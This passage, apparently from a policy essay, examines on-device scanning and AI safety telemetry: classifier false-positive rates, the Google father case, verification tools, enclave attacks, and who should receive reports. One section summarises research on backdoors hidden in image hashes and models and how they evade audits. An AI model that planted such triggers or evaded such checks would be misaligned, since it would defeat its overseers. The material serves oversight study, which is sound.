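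Nobody has published figures that follow the reports through to convictions. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the federal police, Holger Münch, said that the 2024 reports led his officers to pass cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. Several reports may concern the same person, so the other 190,000 were not necessarily useless. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in a year when they received 10,918 reports. In September 2026, members of the far-right AfD asked the German government how many relevant reports had led to investigations, searches or convictions. *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) also asked whether a person checks every match before a prosecution.

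Both sides use this evidence. The detectives' union, the BDK, rejects compulsory scanning but says a substantial share of investigations into child abuse images begin with such reports. Breyer argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that lawmakers should not make scanning permanent when the Commission itself finds the data insufficient to judge whether scanning is proportionate. The reports clearly lead to cases, but the figures don't show how many cases the police would have found without them, or what happened to most of the people wrongly reported.

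### Which detectors come near one in a million

Software that looks for copies of known images appears to make very few false matches. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027%. If that count includes everything its software flagged, the software wrongly flagged at most three items in a million, even if every match was a mistake. Apple's test of NeuralHash, with three false matches in 100 million photographs, suggests an even lower rate. Still, at that rate about one in 1,700 people with 20,000 photographs would have at least one false match, which is why Apple did not plan to act on a single match.

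Matching finds only images that are already on a list, and the IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* points out that somebody has to find and confirm new material before it can be listed. The IWF therefore wants companies to use classifiers as well.

A classifier can look extremely accurate in a test and still be wrong about most of the images it flags on ordinary phones. In its 2022 impact assessment for the proposed law on child abuse material, the Commission cited a classifier made by Thorn, an American charity. At one setting, 99.9% of the images it flagged were abusive, and it found 80% of the abusive images in the test set. If half of the test images were abusive, it wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if it searched 10 million photographs on people's phones, of which 100 were abusive, it would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 8,000 others.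 Only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Text classifiers that guard language models make more mistakes, at least when they are small enough for a phone. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Fedorov and colleagues described in 2024, takes up 440 MB and runs on an ordinary Android phone. In Meta's own tests, it wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless English examples, compared with about 4% for a version with 8 billion parameters. The rate in everyday use should be lower because test sets contain many borderline cases, but it would have to be 80 times lower to reach 0.1%.

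Its scores were also worse in most of the other languages that Meta tested. A vendor that set one threshold for all languages could therefore falsely accuse users more often, or miss more misuse, in some languages. Newer small classifiers support more languages. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025, supports 119, and its smallest version has only 0.6 billion parameters. A classifier may not be equally accurate in every language it supports, so a vendor would need to measure false positives in each one on the kinds of request people actually make.

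Classifiers that run on servers and look for a narrow range of dangerous content do much better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a system aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A successor in January 2026 brought the refusal rate down to 0.05%. That is excellent for a filter, but the rate applies to each request, so if the errors were independent, someone who made 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, the errors would fall more heavily on people who work in chemistry or biology.

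### When the words are the same

Some errors would remain however good the detector became. A nurse who wants to prevent an accident, a crime novelist who needs a plausible plot and a poisoner might all ask a local model how much of a common heart drug would kill an adult. If 10,000 people type that question in exactly the same words in a year and one of them plans a murder, a detector given only the question has to flag all of them or none. More training cannot help, because the text is identical.

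Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". It applies when people could reasonably disagree about whether content is harmful or when the answer depends on the context. A vendor can choose whether to treat such content as safe or unsafe, but neither choice identifies which users intend harm.

The missing context may be on the phone, which probably holds the novelist's earlier chapters and the nurse's work schedule. A detector on the device could read both without sending them to anyone, an advantage over a server that sees only the question. But the poisoner can also claim to be writing a novel. And if the detector reports someone partly because of other material on the phone, a reviewer cannot check the report without seeing that material too.

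Determined users can evade detectors by rewording requests or altering images. In *Chat Control and the Repercussions of Mandatory Communication Detection*, Scarsini notes the same weakness in scanning systems.

### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco took photographs of his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for them before a video consultation. The doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's Android phone also copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage, and two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the story in the New York Times in August 2022.

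A classifier had flagged the pictures, which were new and so could not have been found by matching them with a list. Google's procedure required a person to examine such images before the company reported them, and Google reported the father. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach the father, because his email address and phone number were both from Google and no longer worked.

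The father learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He sent Google the police report that cleared him and asked for his account back. Google refused and stood by its decision when Hill asked about it. A father in Houston, whose son's doctor had also requested photographs, lost his account in the same way and did not get it back when the police cleared him.

Google's human reviewer made the wrong call because they could see the pictures but not the nurse's request. The police correctly cleared the father, but only after going through much of his private life. That ended the criminal investigation but did not restore his email, contacts or years of family photographs.

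Google would not count this case as a mistake in its published error rate. In its EU figures, Google counts a flagged item as an error only if the reviewer does not confirm it, and here Google went on to make a report. Meta would also miss a case like this, because it counts only the decisions it reverses. Both methods can therefore leave out the people whom errors harm most.

### Thresholds, human review and warnings

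The IWF replies that scanning is not mass surveillance, because software flags only content that passes a set risk threshold and nobody sees anything else. A threshold on the number of flags can greatly reduce false reports. If 10 million people each make 1,000 harmless requests, the earlier detector, which wrongly flags one request in a million, will flag about 10,000 people at least once. If its errors are independent, it will flag only about five people twice.

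Apple's threshold of 30 matches relied on the same principle, which works much less well for text classifiers because their errors cluster on people such as the novelist. If 5,000 of the 10 million people ask about poisons for their work and each is flagged dozens of times a year, requiring ten flags would still leave all 5,000 on the list.

Human review helps with isolated mistakes and some repeated ones. In the first example, 10,090 reports reach the reviewers. If they reject 99% of the false reports and accept 95% of the true ones, about 100 innocent people and 86 fraudsters remain. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the people reported are still innocent. The reviewers have also read the private requests of 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. The IWF says reviewers see only flagged content, which limits what they learn about each person but also leaves out context they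 may need to clear someone.

False reports also take time to review. In 2024 the German police sorted through an average of about 270 reports a day that turned out not to be criminally relevant. According to heise online, the volume of reports was already overwhelming the officers who assess them. False reports can therefore delay help for a child whose case is real.

Replacing the report with a warning removes most of the harm to innocent people, because nobody else learns about the flag. The novelist dismisses a message she doesn't need and keeps writing. At an error rate of 0.1%, somebody who makes ten requests a day would see a mistaken warning about every three months. At the 8% that Meta measured for its small classifier, they would see one almost every day, and people would soon ignore the warnings. The developers of Singapore's scam detector also recognise this problem.

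Wrongly refusing a request or blocking content does more harm than a mistaken warning, but it still doesn't accuse anyone. The IWF advocates checking images before an app encrypts them and blocking any that match a known abuse image. False matches are so rare that a mistake would usually mean only that one photograph in someone's library did not send. Abelson and colleagues would still object to the scanner itself. The harm from a wrong refusal by a language model varies much more. The novelist can look up a poison elsewhere, but a nurse dealing with an overdose may need the answer at once.

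Warnings protect innocent users but weaken enforcement. In the first example, the 90 fraudsters the detector recognised could also dismiss the warning, and the police would learn nothing about them.

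## Whether outsiders can check a monitoring system and hold it to its purpose

Suppose a phone maker says its phones check requests for fraud and send out only a noisy count. The phones might already do more, or a later update might make them do more. Outsiders have fairly good technical tools for checking what a system does now. Whether the system keeps to its purpose depends mainly on laws and companies, although the same tools can make a change harder to hide.

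### What each verification tool proves

The phone maker can publish the source code of the program that adds up the counts, but its servers run a compiled version, which could come from different code. The maker can address this with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file. Researchers can then compare their file's fingerprint with the maker's.

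The maker then enters the fingerprint in a transparency log. A typical log computes one fingerprint for each pair of entries, then one for each pair of those fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, depends on every entry. Changing an old entry would change the root. In a log of a million entries, a phone needs only 20 other fingerprints to confirm that an entry is covered by the root, because a million is about 2²⁰. But whoever runs the log could keep two versions and show one of them to a single phone, so independent organisations have to compare or sign the roots.

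Remote attestation connects the logged fingerprint to a running enclave. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclave technology for servers, users must still trust AMD to have built no back door into the chip, to keep its root keys safe and to have written firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust whoever houses the server not to tamper with it physically. Even then, attestation only identifies the code that the enclave loaded. Somebody still has to read that code to check whether it does what the maker says.

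Someone also has to judge the choice of ε. A program that applied ε = 50 could pass all of these checks while giving users almost no protection. Outsiders can object to a bad value only if the company publishes it, which Meta has not yet done for Scam Alert. They also need to know how many totals each phone contributes to.

The detector on the phone is harder to check than the server. The user has no second, trusted device to verify it and must rely on the maker's operating system to run the right version. Researchers can, however, extract the software from their own phones and examine it. Educated Guesswork points out that Apple's claim that outsiders could verify its 2021 photo scanner depended on this kind of inspection.

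| Tool | What it establishes | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The published code produces the program with this fingerprint | Someone competent has read the code |
| Transparency log | The program is on a public list that nobody can quietly rewrite | Everyone sees the same list, and someone examines new entries |
| Remote attestation | The enclave loaded the program with this fingerprint | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the server |
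| Published weights | How the model responds to any input that someone tries | How it responds to inputs that nobody tries |

### Attacks on server enclaves

Attestation is of little use if someone can forge it. Since October 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that a person who can open a server and attach a small device can defeat its enclaves. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, estimated that the hardware for the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost $50 to $1,000. Both worked only on servers with an older type of memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, works on newer servers and takes about three minutes, according to a description in Schneier's (2025) *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which matters for plans to run larger models in enclaves. In September 2026, De Meulemeester,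 Gloor and colleagues (2026) announced a successor, *DDRop*, which an attacker can install in minutes.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the device | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Under $50 | Data in Intel enclaves, which the attacker could also alter; on AMD, a way around an earlier fix |
| WireTap | Physical access | Up to about $1,000 | Protected data and attestation on older Intel servers |
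| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Protected data and signing keys on newer Intel and AMD servers |
| DDRop | Physical access and control of the server | "Low-cost" | Protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD; forged attestation on Intel |

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used the attack, but said that software protections would probably be expensive. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changes to the processor itself, although cloud companies' tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack.

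That defence works well for a bank that rents a server, because the bank can rely on the cloud company to guard the building. With telemetry, the company that users want protection from may own the building, and guards won't stop the owner or a government that can compel the owner. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that an operator could secretly run an enclave on a machine under its physical control and still produce a valid attestation, because the attestation contains no evidence of where the machine is.

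*Proof of Cloud* proposes that the cloud provider sign a second statement confirming that the machine is in its data centre. This would help if one company ran the telemetry and another guarded the servers, because the two would have to collude to defeat the check, as the two servers in Prio would have to collude to break its privacy. It would help much less if Google or Meta ran the telemetry in its own data centres.

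Other attacks on AMD servers need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. The attack in *Mior* (2026) lets the software that manages a server's virtual machines read and change their protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a leak of data from protected virtual machines, and AMD has registered the leak as a vulnerability. A telemetry operator normally controls the managing software, so it may be able to carry out attacks like these.

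The connection between phone and enclave may also have a flaw. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A phone can verify a genuine enclave and still encrypt its data for a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

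Enclaves still protect users from curious employees and many hackers, and an operator that attacked its own servers would risk a scandal. But when a company says it "cannot" read the data, it means that it would have to break into its own equipment to do so. This is a good reason to send enclaves counts instead of transcripts, or to divide each count between two organisations so that no single compromised chip exposes it.

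### An image detector with a hidden second purpose

Even if every chip worked perfectly, the approved software could contain a detector that nobody fully understands. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this danger in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*. They trained image-matching models, of the kind proposed for client-side scanning, to detect both copies of listed images, as advertised, and new photographs of one particular person.

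Jain and colleagues chose ten people from a public collection of face photographs and trained a separate model to find each one, using 100 photographs per person. They then compared these models with ten ordinary ones. The table gives the median results.

| | Ordinary models | Models with the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images that the model found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target that the model flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
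| Harmless images that the model wrongly flagged, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden function therefore did not noticeably affect the advertised job. It became less reliable when the attacker had fewer photographs to train on, and with 25 it found only 35% of the target's new pictures. A single model trained to find all ten people flagged 51% of their pictures.

The search also needs an entry on the list to match. Jain and colleagues showed that one extra entry per person was often enough. An attacker could slightly alter an illegal image so that its hash matched the target's face, while the image looked unchanged to anyone checking the list. The researchers used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images.

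They argue that an auditor with both the model and the list of hashes would probably notice nothing, because the model does not react to faces in general and its internal activity looks normal. An auditor with photographs of the target could easily expose the function, but would have to know whom to look for.

The experiment does not show that the hidden function would have worked in Apple's system. The test models wrongly flagged nearly 0.3% of harmless images, far more than NeuralHash did in Apple's own test. The hidden function still worked at a much stricter setting, where the models flagged about 65% of the target's photographs. Apple's threshold of 30 matches might not have prevented this either, since at a detection rate of 67%, about 45 photographs of the target would be enough to reach it on average.

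Apple's human reviewers would have been a better safeguard, because they would have seen an ordinary portrait and rejected the report. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the flagged pictures, for instance because the law requires companies to send them to a public authority. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the same government supplies the detector and receives the reports.

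### Letting the public check a secret list

A second purpose can also be hidden in the list of images a scanner searches for. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University built a prototype much like Apple's scanner before Apple announced it. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple* (2021) reported that they publicly called the technology dangerous in August 2021. According to 9to5Mac, they had realised that a repressive government could force a company to search for political images instead.

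In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) propose a partial remedy with three checks. Outside groups could certify that they approve the whole list, the company could prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and users would eventually learn of any false match against their own pictures.

Apple's design shows how the second check could work even when the list is secret. Apple's table contains H(x)^α for each listed image x, where α is Apple's secret number, and Apple also publishes G and L = G^α. If an opposition party asked whether its election poster, which has the hash y, was on the list, Apple could publish H(y)^α with a standard cryptographic proof that it had used the same α as in L. Anyone could then confirm that this value was missing from the table on their own phone. The proof would reveal neither α nor any other entry.

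This works only for pictures that someone thinks to ask about. It could also miss the attack that Jain and colleagues describe, because their detector flags pictures whose hashes are close to an entry, and a proof about one exact hash may not cover close matches. The outside groups might also approve the altered image, since it would look like abuse material. Telling users about false matches is more promising, because a journalist who learned that 45 portraits had matched a list of abuse images would have good reason to complain. But the notice might arrive long after the authorities had seen the portraits.

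Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully resolve doubts about either the list or the software that uses it.

### Whether published weights would reveal a hidden function

A scam detector like Meta's has published weights but no list to inspect. Researchers could feed it thousands of political leaflets and see whether it flags any. But a hidden function might respond only to a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, and researchers can't test every phrase.

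Cryptographers have studied whether an auditor could find such a trigger, known as a backdoor, without guessing it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains two levels of access that Goldwasser and colleagues defined. A black-box auditor can only give the model inputs and observe its answers, while a white-box auditor also sees every weight and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable to black-box auditors in any type of model, but they could prove the same for white-box auditors only in some very simple networks.

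*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the white-box result to realistic image classifiers. In one standard test, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and the classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Three existing detection tools did little better than guessing. On average, the share of altered models they flagged was 12 percentage points higher than the share of clean models they flagged, where guessing would give a difference of 0 and perfect detection 100.

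The proof assumes that no efficient program can find a faint statistical pattern in a few coordinates hidden among random noise. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. The proof also compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. An auditor who had the original would therefore see that the weights had changed, but couldn't tell whether the change was innocent.

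The result concerns image classifiers, and the evidence for language models is somewhat more encouraging. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted version, without running the suspect model. The test can often rank part of the backdoor's trigger first among the 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary. But an attacker who knows about the test can train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

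Published weights cannot prove that a detector has no hidden function, but publishing them is still worthwhile. It would expose a detector that its maker had clumsily or openly repurposed. It also preserves evidence. If a whistleblower revealed a trigger in 2030, anyone could check which old versions of the detector had responded to it.

Because nobody can fully inspect the detector's model, it is safer to limit what the detector can report. If it can only add to a noisy total at a small ε, nobody can use it to pick out one dissident, whatever it was secretly trained to detect. If it can send a name and a transcript, preventing that kind of targeting depends entirely on what the model was trained to detect.

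### Britain's plan for phones that block nude images

A government can also change a system's purpose openly. A British plan is a test case. On 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave technology companies three months to make phones and tablets detect and block nude images for children. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the UK government warned that ministers would otherwise legislate, with fines and possibly criminal liability for executives as a last resort. Adults could turn off the block by proving their age.

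Apple had already turned on safety features in Britain for everyone it had not verified as an adult. But its nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. The government wanted to close these gaps because many abuse images come from a child's own camera. In 2024, 91% of the online child sexual abuse reports recorded by the IWF contained material that children had made themselves, often after being groomed or coerced.

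The Record's *UK gives big tech 3 months to create device controls* quotes the Home Office on the phone features: "There is no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting." Shabana Mahmood (2026), then home secretary, gave the same assurance and said the features were not about surveillance.

In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that Apple and Google had made significant commitments, including progress on blocking nude images instead of blurring them, but that these did not match the scale of the problem. She promised a law "as soon as we can" and said the government would reconsider if the companies acted first. She also announced that apps children use would have to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity.

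According to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, Apple said it had given officials its plans for strengthening Communication Safety. Google said it was pleased with the progress and stressed the need to protect privacy. The companies had also warned ministers that a filter might block holiday photographs or pictures taken for a doctor. No bill appears to have followed by early December 2026.

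The plan is client-side scanning by the definition used in the dispute over private messages, but it sends no report, so it avoids the worst consequences of a false positive. Unlike a scam warning that a user can dismiss, the block stays on for children, and adults can turn it off only by proving their age. The promise of "no data collection" cannot literally cover this age check, because somebody has to examine evidence of the user's age. The amount of data involved depends on the method.

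Once the software exists, researchers could check the promise of no reporting fairly well by photographing test images on their own phones and looking for any signal the device sends afterwards. It is harder to know whether the promise will last. The UK government's press release *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published on 9 September, sets out three principles for the law: phones must block nude images in every feature and app, the filter must be on by default, and only a robust age check may lift it. None of the three forbids reporting. This may mean nothing, because the document is a press release and not a bill, but a ban in the law would be stronger than a minister's assurance.

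Critics expect the system to grow. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but said it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to what it called digital ID checks and surveillance software. Child-protection groups, including the NSPCC and the IWF, support the plan, and the IWF says it would make new abuse images much harder to create.

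### Whether such systems grow beyond their purpose

The history of Apple's nudity detector supports part of the critics' prediction. Since 2021 the detector has grown from a feature for children in one messaging app into a default setting in Britain for anyone Apple has not verified as an adult. The British plan also expanded between June and September, when Nandy added the requirement for apps.

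In that time, the detector has spread to more people and become harder to avoid, but it has looked only for nudity and has not reported anyone to Apple, the police or any other new recipient.

Another British system, BT's Cleanfeed filter, did acquire a new target. The telephone company began using it in 2004 to block web pages that the IWF had listed for images of child abuse. In 2011, in *Twentieth Century Fox v BT*, film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. This is the kind of change that Abelson and colleagues predicted, but the filter blocked websites rather than searching phones, and the change came through a public court case.

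The European Union's temporary permission to scan private messages, by contrast, still covers only child sexual abuse and now excludes encrypted messages. Political resistance can apparently stop a monitoring system from expanding, at least for a while.

These cases are too few to show how likely expansion is, but they suggest that it often happens openly and in steps that each seem reasonable. An unannounced change may be more dangerous. British law allows ministers to order companies to provide access to data and forbids the companies from disclosing the orders. In February 2025, after newspapers reported such an order concerning iCloud, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its optional end-to-end encryption for backups and photographs.

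Technical checks could help against a secret order to turn a blocking filter into a reporting one. The phone would need new software to send reports. If phones accepted only software listed in a public log, the new version would have to appear there even if the maker could not discuss it. Researchers could then compare it with the previous version and look for the new connection, which should be easier to find than a trigger hidden in a model's weights. For this to work in Britain, Apple and Google would have to log both the filter and the software around it, which the principles published in September do not require.

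## Who should receive the signals

The good or harm that safety reports do depends on who receives them. A phone maker that learns how often its summariser drops the word "not" can fix the model, and it doesn't need a fraudster's name or the text of a fake bank notice to improve its software. The police could act on the name and the text, but they have no use for the error count.

### Five possible recipients

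| Recipient | Signals it can act on | Incentive to misuse or ignore them | Who defends the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any signal about their own device | Offenders ignore warnings, and honest users tire of false alarms | Opponents of scanning, if the user can switch the detector off; GovTech |
| Vendor | Counts and categories, to fix the model; matches and identities, to block accounts | It could use the data to sell products, or bury bad news | Meta, for Scam Alert's totals; Apple, in its 2021 plan |
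| Independent body | Counts and categories, to compare vendors; matches, if it holds the list | It may depend on vendors for money and data | Mozilla, for splitting trust; Congress, which has companies report abuse images to NCMEC |
| Safety regulator | Counts and categories; excerpts from serious incidents | It may demand more than it needs, or lack the staff to use what it gets | EU and California lawmakers, for serious incidents |
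| Police | Identities, together with a match or an excerpt | They may widen the search, or drown in false reports | Supporters of automatic reports about child abuse |

Only the vendor can repair a vendor-managed model, but it also has the most to lose from evidence of the model's errors. Error totals could help people who sue the vendor, as could the monitoring records that Christakis and Swire describe. If a regulator received the same totals, the vendor would find it harder to hide them, but the regulator would still have to get the vendor to act.

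In Lawfare, Rosenzweig compared three ways a scanner could handle a match with a list of illegal images. It could block the image without reporting it, which protects privacy best. It could notify the company, which could then close the account. Or it could notify the police directly, which they would prefer because companies' reports give them an incomplete picture of how widely the images spread. Rosenzweig expected few users to choose software that informs the police, so direct reporting would probably have to be compulsory.

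An independent body between the company and the state does not fully separate them. NCMEC is a private non-profit, but American law requires companies to send it reports, and Rosenzweig notes that a court might therefore treat it as part of the government.

### Covid totals that the phone makers could not read

During the Covid pandemic, American health authorities received totals from millions of phones through a system that hid what each phone reported from everyone, including Apple and Google. The two companies had launched an alert system in 2020 in which phones that came close to each other exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. If one owner later tested positive and agreed to warn others, the phones that had been nearby detected the match on the device and showed an alert.

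This protected users but left health officials with little information. Stateline's *For States' Covid Contact Tracing Apps, Privacy Tops Utility* (2021) reported that Virginia knew little more than that 2 million phones were taking part and almost 26,000 alerts had gone out. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA*, a presentation by Hankus (2023) for the non-profit MITRE, which later helped to run the analytics, listed "too much privacy" among the alert system's drawbacks for health authorities.

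Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the system they added to fill the gap. It combined noise on each phone with the split trust of Prio:

1. The phone turns its data into yes-or-no answers, such as whether it showed an alert. It flips each answer with probability 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about one time in 3,000.
2. It splits the answers into two shares. It encrypts one for ISRG, the non-profit that now runs Divvi Up, and the other for the National Cancer Institute, a government body.
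3. It sends both to Apple or Google, depending on the phone. The company checks that the report comes from a genuine device, removes the network address and exact time, and forwards the shares without being able to read them.
4. ISRG and the Cancer Institute check that the answers are valid and add up their shares.
5. MITRE combines the two sums and shows the totals to the state's health authority, which decides whether anyone else may see them.

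Noise at ε = 8 gives a single answer almost no protection, since the probability of that answer can differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 depending on the true data. When the servers add many answers together, the occasional false ones help hide everyone's, so the total has a stronger guarantee than any single answer. At δ = 1/100,000, Apple and Google could guarantee an ε below 0.84 with 100,000 phones and below 0.19 with a million. With 10,000 phones, the guarantee was no better than ε = 8, so people in a small deployment depended almost entirely on the two operators not colluding.

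In return, the totals were accurate. With 100,000 phones, the noise typically shifted a count by about six.

Phones sent no data unless both the state and the user had opted in. ISRG reported in June 2021 that eleven states and Washington, D.C. had joined. By 2023, Hankus counted 16 American jurisdictions and 61.9 billion data points, including 3.7 billion from other countries. Twenty-eight states had introduced alerts, so at least 12 were still not using the analytics. In Washington State, about a fifth of alert users shared analytics in the early months.

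### What the health authorities learned

Washington State made the fullest use of the totals. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) covers the year to February 2022. The state already knew from its servers that users had reported about 155,000 positive tests. From the phones' totals, it also learned that about 1.09 million alerts had appeared, how long after exposure they arrived, and what share of the people who saw one later reported a positive test. That share averaged 3.7% while the Alpha variant dominated and 1.6% during the Delta period.

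Elder and colleagues estimated that the alerts prevented 64,000 cases, with a range from 35,000 to 92,000. The range reflects uncertainty about whether people stayed at home after an alert, which the totals did not cover. A survey of volunteers put the share who did at 56%, and the researchers tried values from 30% to 80%. Less noise in the totals would have done little to narrow the range. Meta will face a similar problem with Scam Alert, because a count of warnings cannot show how many people sent the money anyway.

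Noise did matter when numbers were small. Elder and colleagues found counts below 100 much less reliable. If a fifth of Washington's 1.74 million daily users shared analytics, the formula for randomised response gives a typical error of about 11, more than a tenth of such a count. States told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which advised the programme, that the noise made analysis harder when case rates were low. Health officials would have this difficulty at the start of an outbreak, and a safety team would have it when a new kind of misuse began.

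The totals also contained no demographic information, so they could not show whether the alerts served some groups worse than others. Similarly, a count of summariser failures would not reveal the Welsh fault in the earlier example if it left out the phone's language.

California did without this kind of data in its first months. Aronoff-Spencer, Nebeker and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System*, counted 10.9 million activations by July 2021 but could not tell how many phones still had the system switched on. They used visits to a web page to estimate how many people had seen an alert. Ordinary server counts did reveal a serious weakness, which was that users opened 446,634 of the codes for reporting a positive test but used only 68,107 of them (15%) to warn others.

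### Where the Covid system fell short

Many health authorities received totals and did little with them. Linux Foundation Public Health (2021) wrote that only a small number of states had started to make good use of the analytics. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found agencies reluctant to publish their figures, or even to share them privately, because they feared that others would misread them. As a result, researchers could not calculate the most important figure for most places, which was the chance that someone who got an alert was infected. One health authority quoted by Hankus asked for help for the "little guys" who lacked the staff to analyse such complex data. A small regulator that received totals from every phone maker could also lack the staff to analyse them.

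Splitting trust also made faults harder to find. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that the system deliberately made corrupted intermediate results look the same as valid ones, since anything recognisable might reveal an answer. To get predictable test results, engineers had to build versions of the phone software that added no noise. The operators also hosted the two servers with different cloud companies to keep the shares apart. A program on one cloud had to exchange credentials four times to fetch a file from the other, and a mistake in setting up any exchange could have opened a security hole.

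Apple and Google could not read the totals, but they controlled the system. They wrote the software on the phones, and according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*, they shut the alerts down on 18 September 2023. A vendor could likewise cut off an outside recipient of safety telemetry unless a law or contract required it to keep sending reports.

### Sending questions to the data

The United States monitors medicines by sending questions to the organisations that hold patients' records. The Sentinel Initiative describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through its Sentinel system. To find out whether a new drug causes more strokes than an older one, for example, the FDA gives a study design to a coordinating centre. The centre sends a program to insurers and health-care organisations, which run it on their own records and return results without identifying details.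 The centre then combines the results for the FDA. The FDA has no direct access to the records, which stay behind each organisation's firewall.

The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people have records that are still growing, and that more than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to regulatory action or discussion. Contributing to discussion is an easy standard to meet, but the number of studies suggests that a regulator can regularly use answers drawn from records it never sees.

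The FDA uses Sentinel alongside reports about individual patients, which it collects from doctors, patients and companies. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes Sentinel as a complement to the agency's other monitoring. A regulator for local models would probably need both totals and individual reports, because once totals reveal that a summariser has got worse, a volunteered letter and its faulty summary can show how.

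PAPAYA already sends queries to phones for Meta's analysts, so a regulator could in principle do the same. However, an insurer has staff who can object to an improper query, whereas a phone can only apply rules that its maker wrote. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* says that each organisation controls who can access its data. Insurers also keep records because they need them to pay bills, but AICore keeps nothing from a request after processing it. A regulator that heard about a fault in March could not query phones about events in February unless the phones kept a history of what their models did. Thieves and police could then try to obtain that history.

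### What the law asks of developers

Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must actively collect and analyse data about how the system performs after it goes on the market. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

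These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 have little to apply to. Even afterwards, they will not cover most AI that runs on a phone, because the listed uses include recruitment and credit scoring but not general writing tools or summarisers.

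Under separate rules for general-purpose models, developers of models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari points out that this threshold does not account for how the model is used after training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 3 billion parameters, like Apple's standard one, would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use. A 27-billion-parameter model for a laptop would need about 60 trillion, which is closer to current practice.

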